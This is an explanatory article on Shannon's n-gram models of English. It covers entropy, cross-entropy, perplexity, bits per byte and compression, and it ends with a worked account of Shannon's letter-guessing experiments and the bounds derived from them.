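# Shannon's n-gram models of language and their use as baselines for next-token prediction

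## What is an n-gram model, and how are its predictions scored?

An n-gram model is a statistical model that predicts the next letter or word in a text from the few just before it, using probabilities estimated by counting sequences in a body of text called the training corpus. The American mathematician Claude Shannon used such models in 1948 and 1951 to imitate English and to measure how predictable it is. From the 1970s they helped speech recognisers choose between phrases that sound alike, and they were still the most commonly used language models when Goodman surveyed the field in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001). Neural networks have since replaced them in that work. N-gram models remain useful as baselines because they are simple and well understood, so their scores help readers interpret the score of a more complex model.

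### Tokens, contexts and counts

A token is the unit that a model predicts. It can be a letter, a word (with punctuation marks counted as words) or, in most current systems, a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. A single token is a unigram, "the water" is a bigram (Shannon wrote "digram"), and "the water of" is a trigram. The order of an n-gram model is its n, and its context is the n−1 tokens it uses to make each prediction. Some writers instead define the order as the number of tokens in the context. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992), for example, describes its trigram model as a second-order Markov model.

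The starting point is an identity, the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token predictions:

P(w₁ w₂ … w_m) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(w_m | w₁ … w_{m−1})

The rule assumes nothing about language, but its later factors are hard to estimate because their contexts are long. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) ask how probable "blue" is as the next word after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Even the entire web is too small to estimate this by counting how often the phrase occurs and how often "blue" follows it, because people keep writing new sentences.

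An n-gram model gets round this with the Markov assumption, that only the last n−1 tokens matter:

P(w_i | w₁ … w_{i−1}) ≈ P(w_i | w_{i−n+1} … w_{i−1})

A bigram model thus predicts "blue" from "beautifully" alone. Words in English plainly depend on more than the word before them, so the model is an approximation, and we can measure how much this worsens its predictions.

What remains is to fill in the probabilities, and the obvious way is a ratio of counts:

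P(next token | context) = count of (context + next token) / count of context

This is the raw-count estimate, also called the maximum-likelihood estimate because no other choice of probabilities makes the training corpus more probable. Fitting the training corpus this well doesn't guarantee good predictions on other text. If "Chinese" appears 400 times in a million words, its estimated probability is 0.0004, but a million words from another source may contain it far less often.

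The assumption is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who came to it through a dispute about free will, recounted in Hayes's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013). Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician with theological training, had argued that the law of large numbers holds only for independent events. Since crime statistics obey the law, he concluded that the acts behind them must be independent and voluntary. From 1906 onwards, Markov proved that the law also covers events that depend on one another. In 1913 he illustrated the point with Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, which, according to Link's *Traces of the Mouth*, was the first empirical material on which he could check the theory.

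Markov took the first 20,000 letters, leaving out spaces and punctuation, and sorted them by hand into vowels and consonants. He counted 8,638 vowels. If neighbouring letters were independent, there would have been about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but Markov found only 1,104. The raw-count probability of a vowel is 0.43 with no context, 0.13 after a vowel and 0.66 after a consonant. This is a bigram model with two tokens, vowel and consonant. Markov also tabulated the case of two preceding letters, which makes a trigram model, but he was not interested in prediction for its own sake. In 1948, Shannon set out the general n-gram case and generated sample text from it.

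### A corpus of twelve tokens

Real corpora are too large to check by eye, so consider this one:

the cat sat . the cat ran . the dog sat .

It has 12 tokens, counting full stops, and 6 types (distinct tokens). It has 11 bigrams, since every token but the last has a successor. The complete bigram model fits in a small table.

| Context | Next tokens and their counts | Raw-count estimates |
|---|---|---|
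| the | cat 2, dog 1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| cat | sat 1, ran 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog | sat 1 | 1 |
| sat | . 2 | 1 |
| ran | . 1 | 1 |
| . | the 2 | 1 |

(The last full stop has nothing after it, so it does not count as a context.)

If the text so far is "the", the model computes the probability that "cat sat ." comes next by multiplying three entries in the table: P(cat | the) × P(sat | cat) × P(. | sat) = 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. A continuation such as "dog ran ." gets probability zero because "dog ran" never occurs in the corpus. This problem must be fixed before such a model can be used on new text.

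### From probability to bits

A probability of 1/3 for three tokens is hard to compare with a probability for three thousand, because every further factor can only shrink the product. The standard remedy is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and to divide by the number of tokens N:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(w_i | context)

For "cat sat ." the sum is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, or 0.53 bits per token. A token adds zero bits to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, one bit if the probability was 1/2, and ten bits if it was 1/1024. A lower score is better. Machine-learning papers usually call this score the loss and often use natural logarithms, which give it in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.

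Perplexity expresses the same score on another scale, as 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits per token. The bigram model's perplexity here is 2^0.53 = 1.44. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words has perplexity 100. On "cat sat .", a model that gives each of the six types probability 1/6 has perplexity 6. A unigram model, which uses each token's overall frequency and ignores context, has perplexity 5.24, so nearly all of the bigram model's gain over the uniform model comes from context.

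The same pattern holds at a realistic size. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the unigram model, 170 for the bigram and 109 for the trigram, or 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. A 20% reduction in perplexity is equivalent to a reduction of 0.32 bits per word, and Goodman remarked in a footnote that researchers probably prefer to report perplexity because the percentage sounds much better.

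### The floor under every score

No model can drive its cross-entropy down to zero on ordinary text, because writers do not always choose the predictable word. The entropy of a source measures how much unpredictability is there for any model to face. For a single choice among outcomes with probabilities p,

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) derives the formula from three requirements on a measure of uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should increase with the number of equally likely outcomes, and when a choice happens in two stages, it should equal the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second. Only this formula satisfies all three, apart from the choice of unit. The third requirement lets us add up bits token by token along a text. If the true probabilities of "cat" and "dog"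 after "the" were 2/3 and 1/3, the entropy of that choice would be 0.92 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin.

If the source has probabilities p and the model uses q, the average number of bits needed per outcome is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q. Jurafsky and Martin borrow a racing example that shows how cross-entropy can exceed entropy. A gambler backs one of eight horses: the first half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, the fourth a sixteenth, and each of the other four one time in 64. The entropy is 2 bits. A model that treats the eight horses as equally likely needs 3 bits per race, one more than the entropy. The opposite mistake adds more bits. If the gambler picks evenly and the model uses the uneven probabilities, the entropy is 3 bits and the cross-entropy is 4.25 bits.

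The excess is never negative, and the proof is short. Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), averaging over the source gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1. Setting x = q/p and averaging over p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0. The left-hand side is −D in nats, so D is at least zero, and it is zero only if q equals p throughout. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) applies the same decomposition to whole sequences, so the lower bound holds for texts of any length. Per token, the lower bound is the entropy rate, the uncertainty that remains about the next token as the known context grows indefinitely. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows that the lowest achievable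 loss per token tends to this rate for a stationary source, one whose statistics do not change over time.

The result holds only on average. In the example above, the true model scores 0.58 bits when "cat" follows "the", which is below the entropy of 0.92, and 1.58 bits when "dog" does. These differences cancel out over a long enough sample if the source is stationary and ergodic (roughly, any one long sample is representative of the whole). English is not strictly stationary, as Jurafsky and Martin concede, so any figure for its entropy is an approximation.

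The model must also be scored on text that was not used to build it. The toy bigram model scores 0.43 bits per token on the eleven bigrams of its own corpus, and a lookup table that stored the corpus in order would score zero, but we would learn nothing about English from that score. Brown and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a model built with knowledge of the test text could give that text probability one. Even restricting the model to the characters that occur in the test text would have lowered their cross-entropy noticeably, and the result would no longer have been a valid upper bound on the entropy of English.

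### A predictor is also a compressor

The bits used to score a model can also be literal binary digits in a file, because arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a lossless compressor. Arithmetic coding represents a text as an interval between 0 and 1, and each token multiplies the interval's width by the token's probability.

To encode "cat sat ." after "the", the coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it according to the model's probabilities, giving "cat" the part from 0 to 2/3 and "dog" the rest. The token is "cat", so the coder keeps the first part. It splits that in half, with "sat" from 0 to 1/3 and "ran" from 1/3 to 2/3, and keeps the first half. The full stop has probability 1, so it leaves the interval unchanged. The final interval has width 1/3, the probability of the continuation, and any number inside it identifies the text. Binary numbers that begin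 0.00 fall between 0 and 1/4, which is inside the interval, so two binary digits are enough. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions, finds which part contains the number at each step, and recovers the tokens.

The more probable a text is, the wider its final interval and the fewer digits are needed to locate it. The code's length exceeds −log₂ of the text's probability by less than two bits, however long the text is. So for anything longer than a few words, the size of the compressed file is almost exactly the model's cross-entropy times the number of tokens. Shannon proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy of the source. Brown and colleagues could therefore describe their trigram model as a compressor. The plain character code for their test text used 8 bits per character, a code based on single-character frequencies used 4.46, and the trigram model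 used 1.75.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural language model as a compressor on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The compression program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), reduced it to 8.9%, although it read the text in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. But the decoder also needs the model, and with the parameters included, the compressed version was about fourteen times the size of the original. Conversely, any compressor, including gzip, can be used as a predictor by assigning each text the probability 2^(−length of its compressed file in bits).

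### Bits per byte

Loss per token has a weakness as a yardstick, which is that different models have different tokens. A model that predicts long pieces of words makes fewer predictions per page, and each one is harder. Comparing its perplexity with that of a letter-by-letter model is like comparing prices per packet when the packets differ in size. Dividing the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem, since the bytes are the same for everyone. (In plain English text one character takes one byte.) The conversion from the usual training loss is

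bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a public contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026 to build the best language model within 16 megabytes. Entrants could choose their own vocabularies, so the organisers scored them in bits per byte. A vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covered about 2.4 bytes of the test text per token, and one of 8,192 covered about 3.7. With the smaller vocabulary, a loss of 2.0 nats per token is 2.0 / (0.693 × 2.4) = 1.20 bits per byte, close to the 1.22 of the contest's starting model. A model with the larger vocabulary reaches the same 1.20 at a loss of 3.08 nats per token. The two models would predict the text equally well, even though their perplexities would be 7.4 and 21.8.

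### Neural language models and the same loss

Like an n-gram model, a neural language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but it computes the probabilities instead of looking them up. It turns each token of the context into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers of arithmetic governed by its parameters. This produces one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, uses an operation called attention. At each position, it forms a weighted mixture of the vectors at that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on what those vectors contain. A word hundreds of tokens back can therefore affect the prediction directly. Transformers also have a limited window, so in a formal sense they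 are Markov models of very high order. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), they differ from n-gram models because they learn representations from which they can generalise, while an n-gram model stores counts. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other, which doesn't happen in a table of counts because the two words are unrelated entries.

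Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to lower the cross-entropy defined above, which is the average of −log P(next token | context) over the training text. Transformers share this objective with other neural designs, and the raw-count estimate also minimises it for a fixed context length. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) splits the training loss into the entropy of the next-token frequencies observed in the training text, which no model can reduce, and the divergence of the model's probabilities from those frequencies. A network therefore does best on its own training text by reproducing a table of raw counts with the whole context as the key. It cannot match the table exactly, as *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) explains, because most tokens never follow a given context and a softmax with finite scores cannot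 output an exact zero. This mismatch is an advantage on new text, because the table has no entry for a context that the training text did not contain.

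## How did Shannon use n-grams to imitate and measure English?

The 1948 paper starts from the engineering problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to this problem. The equipment has to work for every message the sender might pick, but some messages are far more likely than others. A code that gives short signals to likely messages and long ones to unlikely messages reduces the average transmission time. Telegraphers already did this to some extent. In Morse code, the most common English letter, E, is a single dot, while Q, X and Z take longer sequences. A standard anniversary greeting could be sent as a few numbers.

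How much such a code can save depends on the probabilities of the messages. Shannon therefore treated the source of messages as a stochastic process, which produces one symbol after another according to probabilities that may depend on the symbols before. Written English counts as such a source if its statistics are stable enough to design a code around, even though writers don't choose their letters by chance. Shannon introduced n-gram models as a series of artificial languages, each closer to English than the last.

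### Six imitations of English

Shannon printed a sample from each of six approximations to English, four built from letters and two from words. The letter versions use 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a space).

| Approximation | Probability of the next token | Start of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, order 0 | The same for all 27 symbols | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Letters, order 1 | Its frequency in English | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
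| Letters, order 2 | Its frequency after the previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Letters, order 3 | Its frequency after the previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| Words, order 1 | Its frequency in English | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Words, order 2 | Its frequency after the previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON |

The order of each of Shannon's approximations equals the n of an n-gram model, so the second-order approximation is a bigram model. By the third order, the letters form pronounceable invented words such as "DEMONSTURES" and "REPTAGIN". Shannon then switched from letters to words, which he judged easier and better than continuing with sequences of four or more letters.

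For the first two samples, Shannon used a book of random numbers, along with a table of letter frequencies for the second. Tables of letter pairs, letter triples and words also existed, but he used a simpler method that gave the same result. To build the letter-bigram sample, he opened a book at random, picked a letter on the page and wrote it down. He then opened the book at another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the letter after it. He repeated the search with each new letter. Each step in effect samples from the raw-count estimate without counting, because it draws at random from the letters that follow the current one in the book, in roughly the right proportions.

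This method takes more reading when the letter or words being sought are rarer. With spaces included, E makes up about a tenth of English text, so a reader finds one within about ten symbols. Finding a word that occurs once in 10,000 words takes 10,000 words of reading on average, and most pairs of words are much rarer than that. Shannon thought further approximations would be interesting but found that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

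Shannon claimed that the samples resemble ordinary English noticeably more at every step, and that each has reasonably good structure over about twice the range used to build it. In the letter-bigram sample, for instance, most four-letter stretches would fit into a good sentence. A four-letter stretch contains three overlapping pairs, all of them found in English, and that is often enough to make the whole stretch possible. In the word-bigram sample, good structure can extend well beyond twice the range. Shannon described ten consecutive words from it, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", as not at all unreasonable.

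Third, and more generally, Shannon thought that a sufficiently complex stochastic process would represent a source of messages satisfactorily. His samples are weak evidence for this, because he gives only one short sample of each kind, judged by eye, and the ten words are a favourable extract from a passage that ends "who ever told the problem for an unexpected". The samples do show that the text resembles English more closely over short stretches as the order increases. That does not settle whether any finite order would be enough for whole sentences, and the linguist Noam Chomsky later argued that none would.

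### The entropy of a source

Samples give an impression of how closely a model approximates English, but engineers need a numerical measure. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a single choice. A source makes a long series of choices whose probabilities change with the context, so Shannon defined its entropy as the average uncertainty of the next choice, weighted by how often each context occurs.

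One of Shannon's artificial languages has three letters, and the probability of each letter depends only on the letter before it.

| Last letter | Share of the text | Next letter | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/27 | B 4/5, C 1/5 | 0.722 |
| B | 16/27 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 1.000 |
| C | 2/27 | A 1/2, B 2/5, C 1/10 | 1.361 |

The weighted average is 0.934 bits per letter. The uncertainty would be 1.254 bits for someone who knew only the overall frequencies of the three letters, and log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for someone who knew only the alphabet. Knowing the previous letter therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.320 bits compared with knowing only the frequencies. Also knowing the letter before that doesn't reduce it further, because in this language each letter depends only on the one before it.

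These numbers determine how many bits it takes to transmit a long text, because of a theorem in the 1948 paper. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, almost all the probability of a long text of N symbols falls on about 2^(HN) sequences, each with a probability of roughly 2^(−HN). A sender can number these sequences and transmit only the number of the one that occurs, which takes about HN binary digits. A thousand letters of the three-letter language thus need about 934 bits, while a code that ignored the statistics would use 1,585.

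Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, or how far back the dependence between letters reaches. Shannon therefore used a series of quantities that approach H, called F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, where F_N is the average uncertainty about a letter when the previous N−1 letters are known. F_N is also the entropy of the Nth-order approximation, so each letter sample in the table above has a corresponding entropy value.

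Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) calls F_N the N-gram entropy. Write b for a block of N−1 letters and j for the letter that follows it. Then

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

where the sum runs over all blocks and all next letters. The conditional probability p(j | b) equals p(b, j)/p(b), and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(b, j) + Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

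The second sum needs only p(b), because summing p(b, j) over every possible next letter gives p(b). The first term is the entropy of blocks of N letters, and the second subtracts the entropy of blocks of N−1 letters. In the three-letter language, pairs have an entropy of 2.188 bits and single letters 1.254 bits, so the difference is again 0.934 bits.

F_N never increases as N grows, because a predictor can always ignore the extra letter of context. As N goes to infinity, F_N approaches the entropy rate H. For any finite N, F_N is the lowest average cross-entropy that a model using only the previous N−1 letters can achieve.

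### The values for English

Calculating F_N for English requires only tables of how often letters, pairs and triples occur. Shannon took these from *Secret and Urgent*, a book on codes and ciphers by Fletcher Pratt, and calculated F_N twice, once for the 26 letters alone and once with the space as a 27th symbol.

| Bits per symbol | F₀ | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | From word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
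| 26 letters | 4.70 | 4.14 | 3.56 | 3.3 | 2.62 |
| 27 symbols | 4.76 | 4.03 | 3.32 | 3.1 | 2.14 |

F₀ is by definition the logarithm of the alphabet's size, log₂ 26 = 4.70. For F₁ one multiplies the frequency of each letter by minus its logarithm and adds up the 26 results, which gives 4.14. The same sum over the 676 possible pairs gives 7.70 bits per pair. The first letter of a pair accounts for 4.14 of those bits, so

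F₂ = 7.70 − 4.14 = 3.56 bits per letter

and the triples, at 11.0 bits, give F₃ = 11.0 − 7.7 = 3.3. As effective numbers of choices, the four values are 26, 17.6, 11.8 and 9.8. Two letters of context reduce the choice to about the equivalent of ten equally likely letters.

F₁ is lower with 27 symbols than with 26 because the space is so common, at 18.2% of the text. Choosing a symbol can be split into two stages, first whether it is a space and then, if not, which letter it is. The first stage has an entropy of 0.68 bits, and the second adds 4.14 bits in the 81.8% of cases where the symbol is a letter, for a total of 4.07, close to Shannon's 4.03. With longer contexts, the space becomes almost completely predictable. The same information is then spread over 5.5 symbols per word instead of 4.5 letters, so Shannon expected the 27-symbol values to settle at 4.5/5.5, or 0.818, of the 26-letter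 values.

The series stops at F₃ because Shannon had no frequency tables for sequences of four letters or more. Even the table of triples was incomplete, since it covered only triples inside a word. In TWO WORDS, with the space ignored, the triples WOW and OWO bridge the two words, and the table left out all such cases. Shannon made a rough repair. An average word has 4.5 letters, and one triple starts at each letter, so there are 4.5 triples per word, of which about 2.5 lie inside the word and two run across the boundary. The corrected probability is

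p(i, j, k) = (2.5/4.5) p′(i, j, k) + (1/4.5) r(i) p(j, k) + (1/4.5) p(i, j) s(k)

Here p′ is the probability in the table, r(i) is the probability that a word ends in i, and s(k) is the probability that a word begins with k. The last two terms treat the end of one word and the start of the next as independent.

Shannon called F₃ less reliable than the earlier values, partly because of this approximation and partly because of sampling error. There are 17,576 possible triples, and the observed frequency of a rare one may be far from its true probability. Guerrero (2009), in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English*, shows how this sampling problem affects longer blocks. Guerrero counted blocks of characters in 21 novels separately, keeping capitals and punctuation. F₃ was between 2.6 and 3.0 bits, below Shannon's 3.1 despite the much larger alphabet. This is probably because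 Shannon's assumption of independence raised his estimate and the limited size of each novel lowered Guerrero's.

At larger N, the samples are too small to give meaningful estimates. For *Heart of Darkness*, with about 207,000 characters, Guerrero's estimate falls from 1.88 bits at F₄ to 0.55 at F₆ and is below zero by F₉. For *Don Quixote*, ten times as long, it stays positive until F₁₂. A real conditional entropy cannot be negative. The estimates fall this far because nearly every long block occurs only once in the book, so the measured entropy of blocks stops growing with their length, and the difference between one length and the next collapses. Tables for eight or ten letters would have been useful to Shannon only if they were based on an enormous amount of text.

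### The word-based estimate and its correction

Word frequencies offered a way to reach beyond three letters. Shannon had a published count in which "the" made up 7.1% of running words and "of" 3.4%. He plotted the frequencies against rank on logarithmic scales and got roughly a straight line, as the linguist George Zipf had found in many languages. The line corresponds to

p_n = 0.1/n

for the nth most frequent word. The formula is too high for the commonest words (it gives "the" 10%), and it can't hold for ever, because the sum of 0.1/n grows without limit while probabilities must add up to 1. Shannon therefore cut it off at the rank where the total reaches 1, which he gave as 8,727. He put the entropy at 11.82 bits per word. Division by 4.5 letters gives the 2.62 bits in the table.

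Both numbers are wrong. The total reaches 1 when 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n reaches 10. That sum is very close to ln n + 0.577, so the cutoff is near e^9.423, or 12,367. At rank 8,727 the total is only 0.965. With the right cutoff, the entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ p_n log₂ p_n = log₂ 10 × Σ 0.1/n + 0.1 × Σ (log₂ n)/n = 3.322 + 6.394 = 9.716 bits per word

Stopping at rank 8,727 would give even less, about 9.14 bits. Shannon may have used the tabulated frequencies for the most common words and the formula only for the rest, which could explain the 8,727 but not the 11.82. The probabilities would add up to 1 at rank 8,727 if the top 100 words made up 55% of the text instead of the 52% that the formula gives them. Even if those 100 words were equally frequent, which would maximize their entropy, the result would be only 10.04 bits.

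Yavuz (1974) published a correction in *Zipf's law and entropy*, using a vocabulary of 12,366 words, the last rank before the total probability passes 1. The abstract gives the entropy as 9.27 bits, presumably 9.72 with two digits transposed. Counts from books also support the lower, corrected value. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (2019) reports 10.27 bits per word for more than 40,000 English books, whose vocabulary of 2.3 million types includes misspellings and other noise. The figure falls to 9.45 bits when the vocabulary is restricted to the 11,042 most common types made only of plain letters, with Roman numerals removed.

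The correction lowers the word-based values from 2.62 to 2.16 bits per letter, and from 2.14 to 1.77 bits per symbol when the space is included. It also makes two of Shannon's estimates inconsistent. He judged that the word-based figure matched F₅ or F₆ better than the F₄ or so suggested by an average word length of 4.5 letters, because letters constrain one another more strongly within a word than across a word boundary. He separately estimated F₈ at about 2.3 bits. F₅ and F₆ cannot be lower than F₈, so the original 2.62 was compatible with that estimate, but the corrected 2.16 means that either the match or the F₈ estimate is wrong. For 27 symbols, *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* gives an uncertainty below 2 bits at a range of six letters, so Shannon's 2.14 is too high to match.

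The flaw in the word calculation does not affect Shannon's best-known estimate, about one bit per letter for ordinary literary English. That estimate came from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text.

### Redundancy

Shannon turned entropy into a statement about English as a whole by comparing it with the largest value the alphabet allows:

redundancy = 1 − H / log₂(alphabet size)

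(The 1948 paper calls the ratio itself the relative entropy, a name that now usually refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) With F_N in place of H, the 26-letter values give a redundancy of 12% from letter frequencies alone, 24% from pairs and 30% from triples. In 1948 Shannon put the redundancy at roughly 50% for structure spanning up to about eight letters. Shannon took this to mean that the structure of English determines about half of what a writer puts down, and the writer is free to choose the rest. The best code that took account of this structure and used the same alphabet would shorten a long text by about half.

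Shannon reported that several independent methods put the redundancy of English near 50%. One was to calculate the entropy of his approximations to English. Another was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If a reader can do so when half are missing, the remaining half must have carried all the information, so the redundancy must be more than 50%. A third method relied on results from cryptography, which the paper doesn't spell out.

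Shannon also connected redundancy with crossword puzzles, stating without proof that large ones are just possible at 50%. The argument can be filled in. Let R be the redundancy and L the logarithm of the alphabet's size, so that a grid of M squares can be filled in 2^(LM) ways. Reading along the rows, only a fraction 2^(−RLM) of these fillings are acceptable text. The columns must also be acceptable, and if the two requirements are independent, the number of fillings that satisfy both is

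2^(LM) × 2^(−RLM) × 2^(−RLM) = 2^(LM(1 − 2R))

For a large grid, this number is enormous if R is below 1/2 and practically zero if R is above it. A third dimension adds another factor of 2^(−RLM) and lowers the limit to 1/3, Shannon's figure for three-dimensional puzzles. The assumption of independence corresponds to his condition that the constraints of the language be "rather chaotic and random". Real crosswords are easier to construct than this, because they have black squares and their words need not form sentences.

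Estimates of the redundancy of English depend on the amount of context and the kind of text. By 1951 Shannon had raised his estimate to roughly 75% for contexts of up to 100 letters, based on the guessing experiments. He expected structure across paragraphs and chapters to raise it further, but warned that the values become more erratic at such lengths and depend more on the type of text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used neural language models to extend the measurements to much longer contexts. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the number of bits per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, whereas on poems it was higher and seemed to level off.

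## How predictable is English?

Shannon could use frequency tables to calculate entropy only up to F₃, the uncertainty about a letter for someone who knows the two letters before it. For longer contexts, he relied on people. He argued in 1951 that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, and uses it to correct a misprint or finish another person's sentence. He used a guessing game to turn that knowledge into a number of bits.

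### The guessing game

In the simplest version, the subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the correct letter, and then guesses the next with all the text so far in view. The space counts as a letter, so there are 27 possible symbols. In a 129-letter passage about a dimly lit room, the subject guessed 89 letters correctly, or 69%. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the most continuations are possible. In POLISHED, for instance, the subject missed P, L and S but got the other five letters.

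In the second version, the subject keeps guessing until the letter is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for 8, and more than five for only 8. The passage begins "THERE IS NO REVERSE", and the letters of REVERSE took 15, 1, 17, 1, 1, 1 and 2 guesses. Shannon considered such scores typical of a good subject reading ordinary literary English. Scores were usually somewhat poorer for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

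To measure how the scores depend on context, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed each sample letter by letter from the start, which gave 100 predictions for every context length from 0 to 14 letters. In a similar test, the subject had about 100 letters of context. The subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. For contexts of zero and one letter, Shannon used the tables alone to calculate how well the best possible guesser would do.

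Shannon also tried the game backwards, with the subject guessing the letter before the known ones. This felt much harder, but the subject got 66 letters in 100 at the first guess, compared with 70 forwards. In theory F_N is the same in both directions, because reversing a text doesn't change the entropy of its blocks.

### Why the guess numbers can replace the text

Shannon's argument starts with an imaginary twin of the subject who always makes the same guesses in the same situation. Suppose the twin has the text "THERE IS NO" and the number of guesses the subject needed for each of the next seven letters: 15, 1, 17, 1, 1, 1, 2. The twin's fifteenth guess for the next letter is R, as the subject's was. The twin's first guess for the letter after that is E, and so on until REVERSE is complete. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the letters.

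The argument also works without the twin. The subject could rank all 27 symbols in advance for every possible block of preceding letters, and the sender and receiver could both use that list. Nobody could write such a list for blocks of 100 letters, but the argument requires only that each block have a fixed ranking.

Translating the text into numbers makes the redundancy of English much easier to measure. In the original text, the constraints are spread over long combinations of letters, and the most common symbol, the space, makes up only 18% of the symbols. In the translated text with 100 letters of context, about 80% of the symbols are 1s. A hundred trials are enough to estimate roughly how often a person needs one guess, two or ten, but far too few to estimate the probabilities of 100-letter blocks.

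### From guess numbers to bounds

Let q_i be the fraction of letters that the subject finds at the ith guess. In any particular context each letter has its own guess number, so the uncertainty about the number equals the uncertainty about the letter. On average over contexts, that is F_N. Someone who doesn't know the context can't be less uncertain about the number than someone who does, so the entropy of the guess numbers by themselves is an upper bound:

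F_N ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The inequality holds for good and bad guessers alike, provided that they always use the same ranking in the same context.

The lower bound requires an ideal guesser, who always tries the letters in order of decreasing probability. In one context, call these probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and picture them as a descending staircase. Cut the staircase into horizontal slabs. The slab that covers exactly the first i letters has height p_i − p_{i+1} and contains a total probability of i(p_i − p_{i+1}). Within it, the i letters are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ i bits. Now imagine that the source first picks a slab and then a letter from it. Telling the guesser which slab it picked can only reduce the average uncertainty, so the uncertainty without that hint is at least Σ i(p_i − p_{i+1}) log₂ i. Averaging over all contexts turns each p_i into q_i:

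F_N ≥ Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i

Guess numbers alone do not determine the entropy. Suppose an ideal guesser needs one guess for 75% of letters and two for the other 25%. This would happen if every letter were a choice between two candidates with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits per letter. It would also happen if half the letters were certain and the other half were even choices between two candidates, which gives 0.5 bits. These two entropies are exactly the upper and lower bounds.

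### The test with 100 letters of context

With about 100 letters known, the 100 predictions came out as follows.

| Guess at which the subject was right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | 80 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the upper bound, each fraction is multiplied by minus its logarithm. The 80 first guesses contribute 0.80 × 0.322 = 0.258 bits and the 7 second guesses 0.07 × 3.837 = 0.269. Adding the rest in order, with the four single letters together at the end, gives

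0.258 + 0.269 + 0.152 + 0.186 + 0.113 + 0.266 = 1.24 bits per letter

In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney calculates an upper bound of 1.242 and a lower bound of 0.648 from these counts. The lower bound needs correcting because its derivation assumes that the fractions never increase from one guess to the next, but here the counts rise from 0 at the third guess to 4 at the fifth. Sorting the counts into decreasing order gives a lower bound of 0.59.

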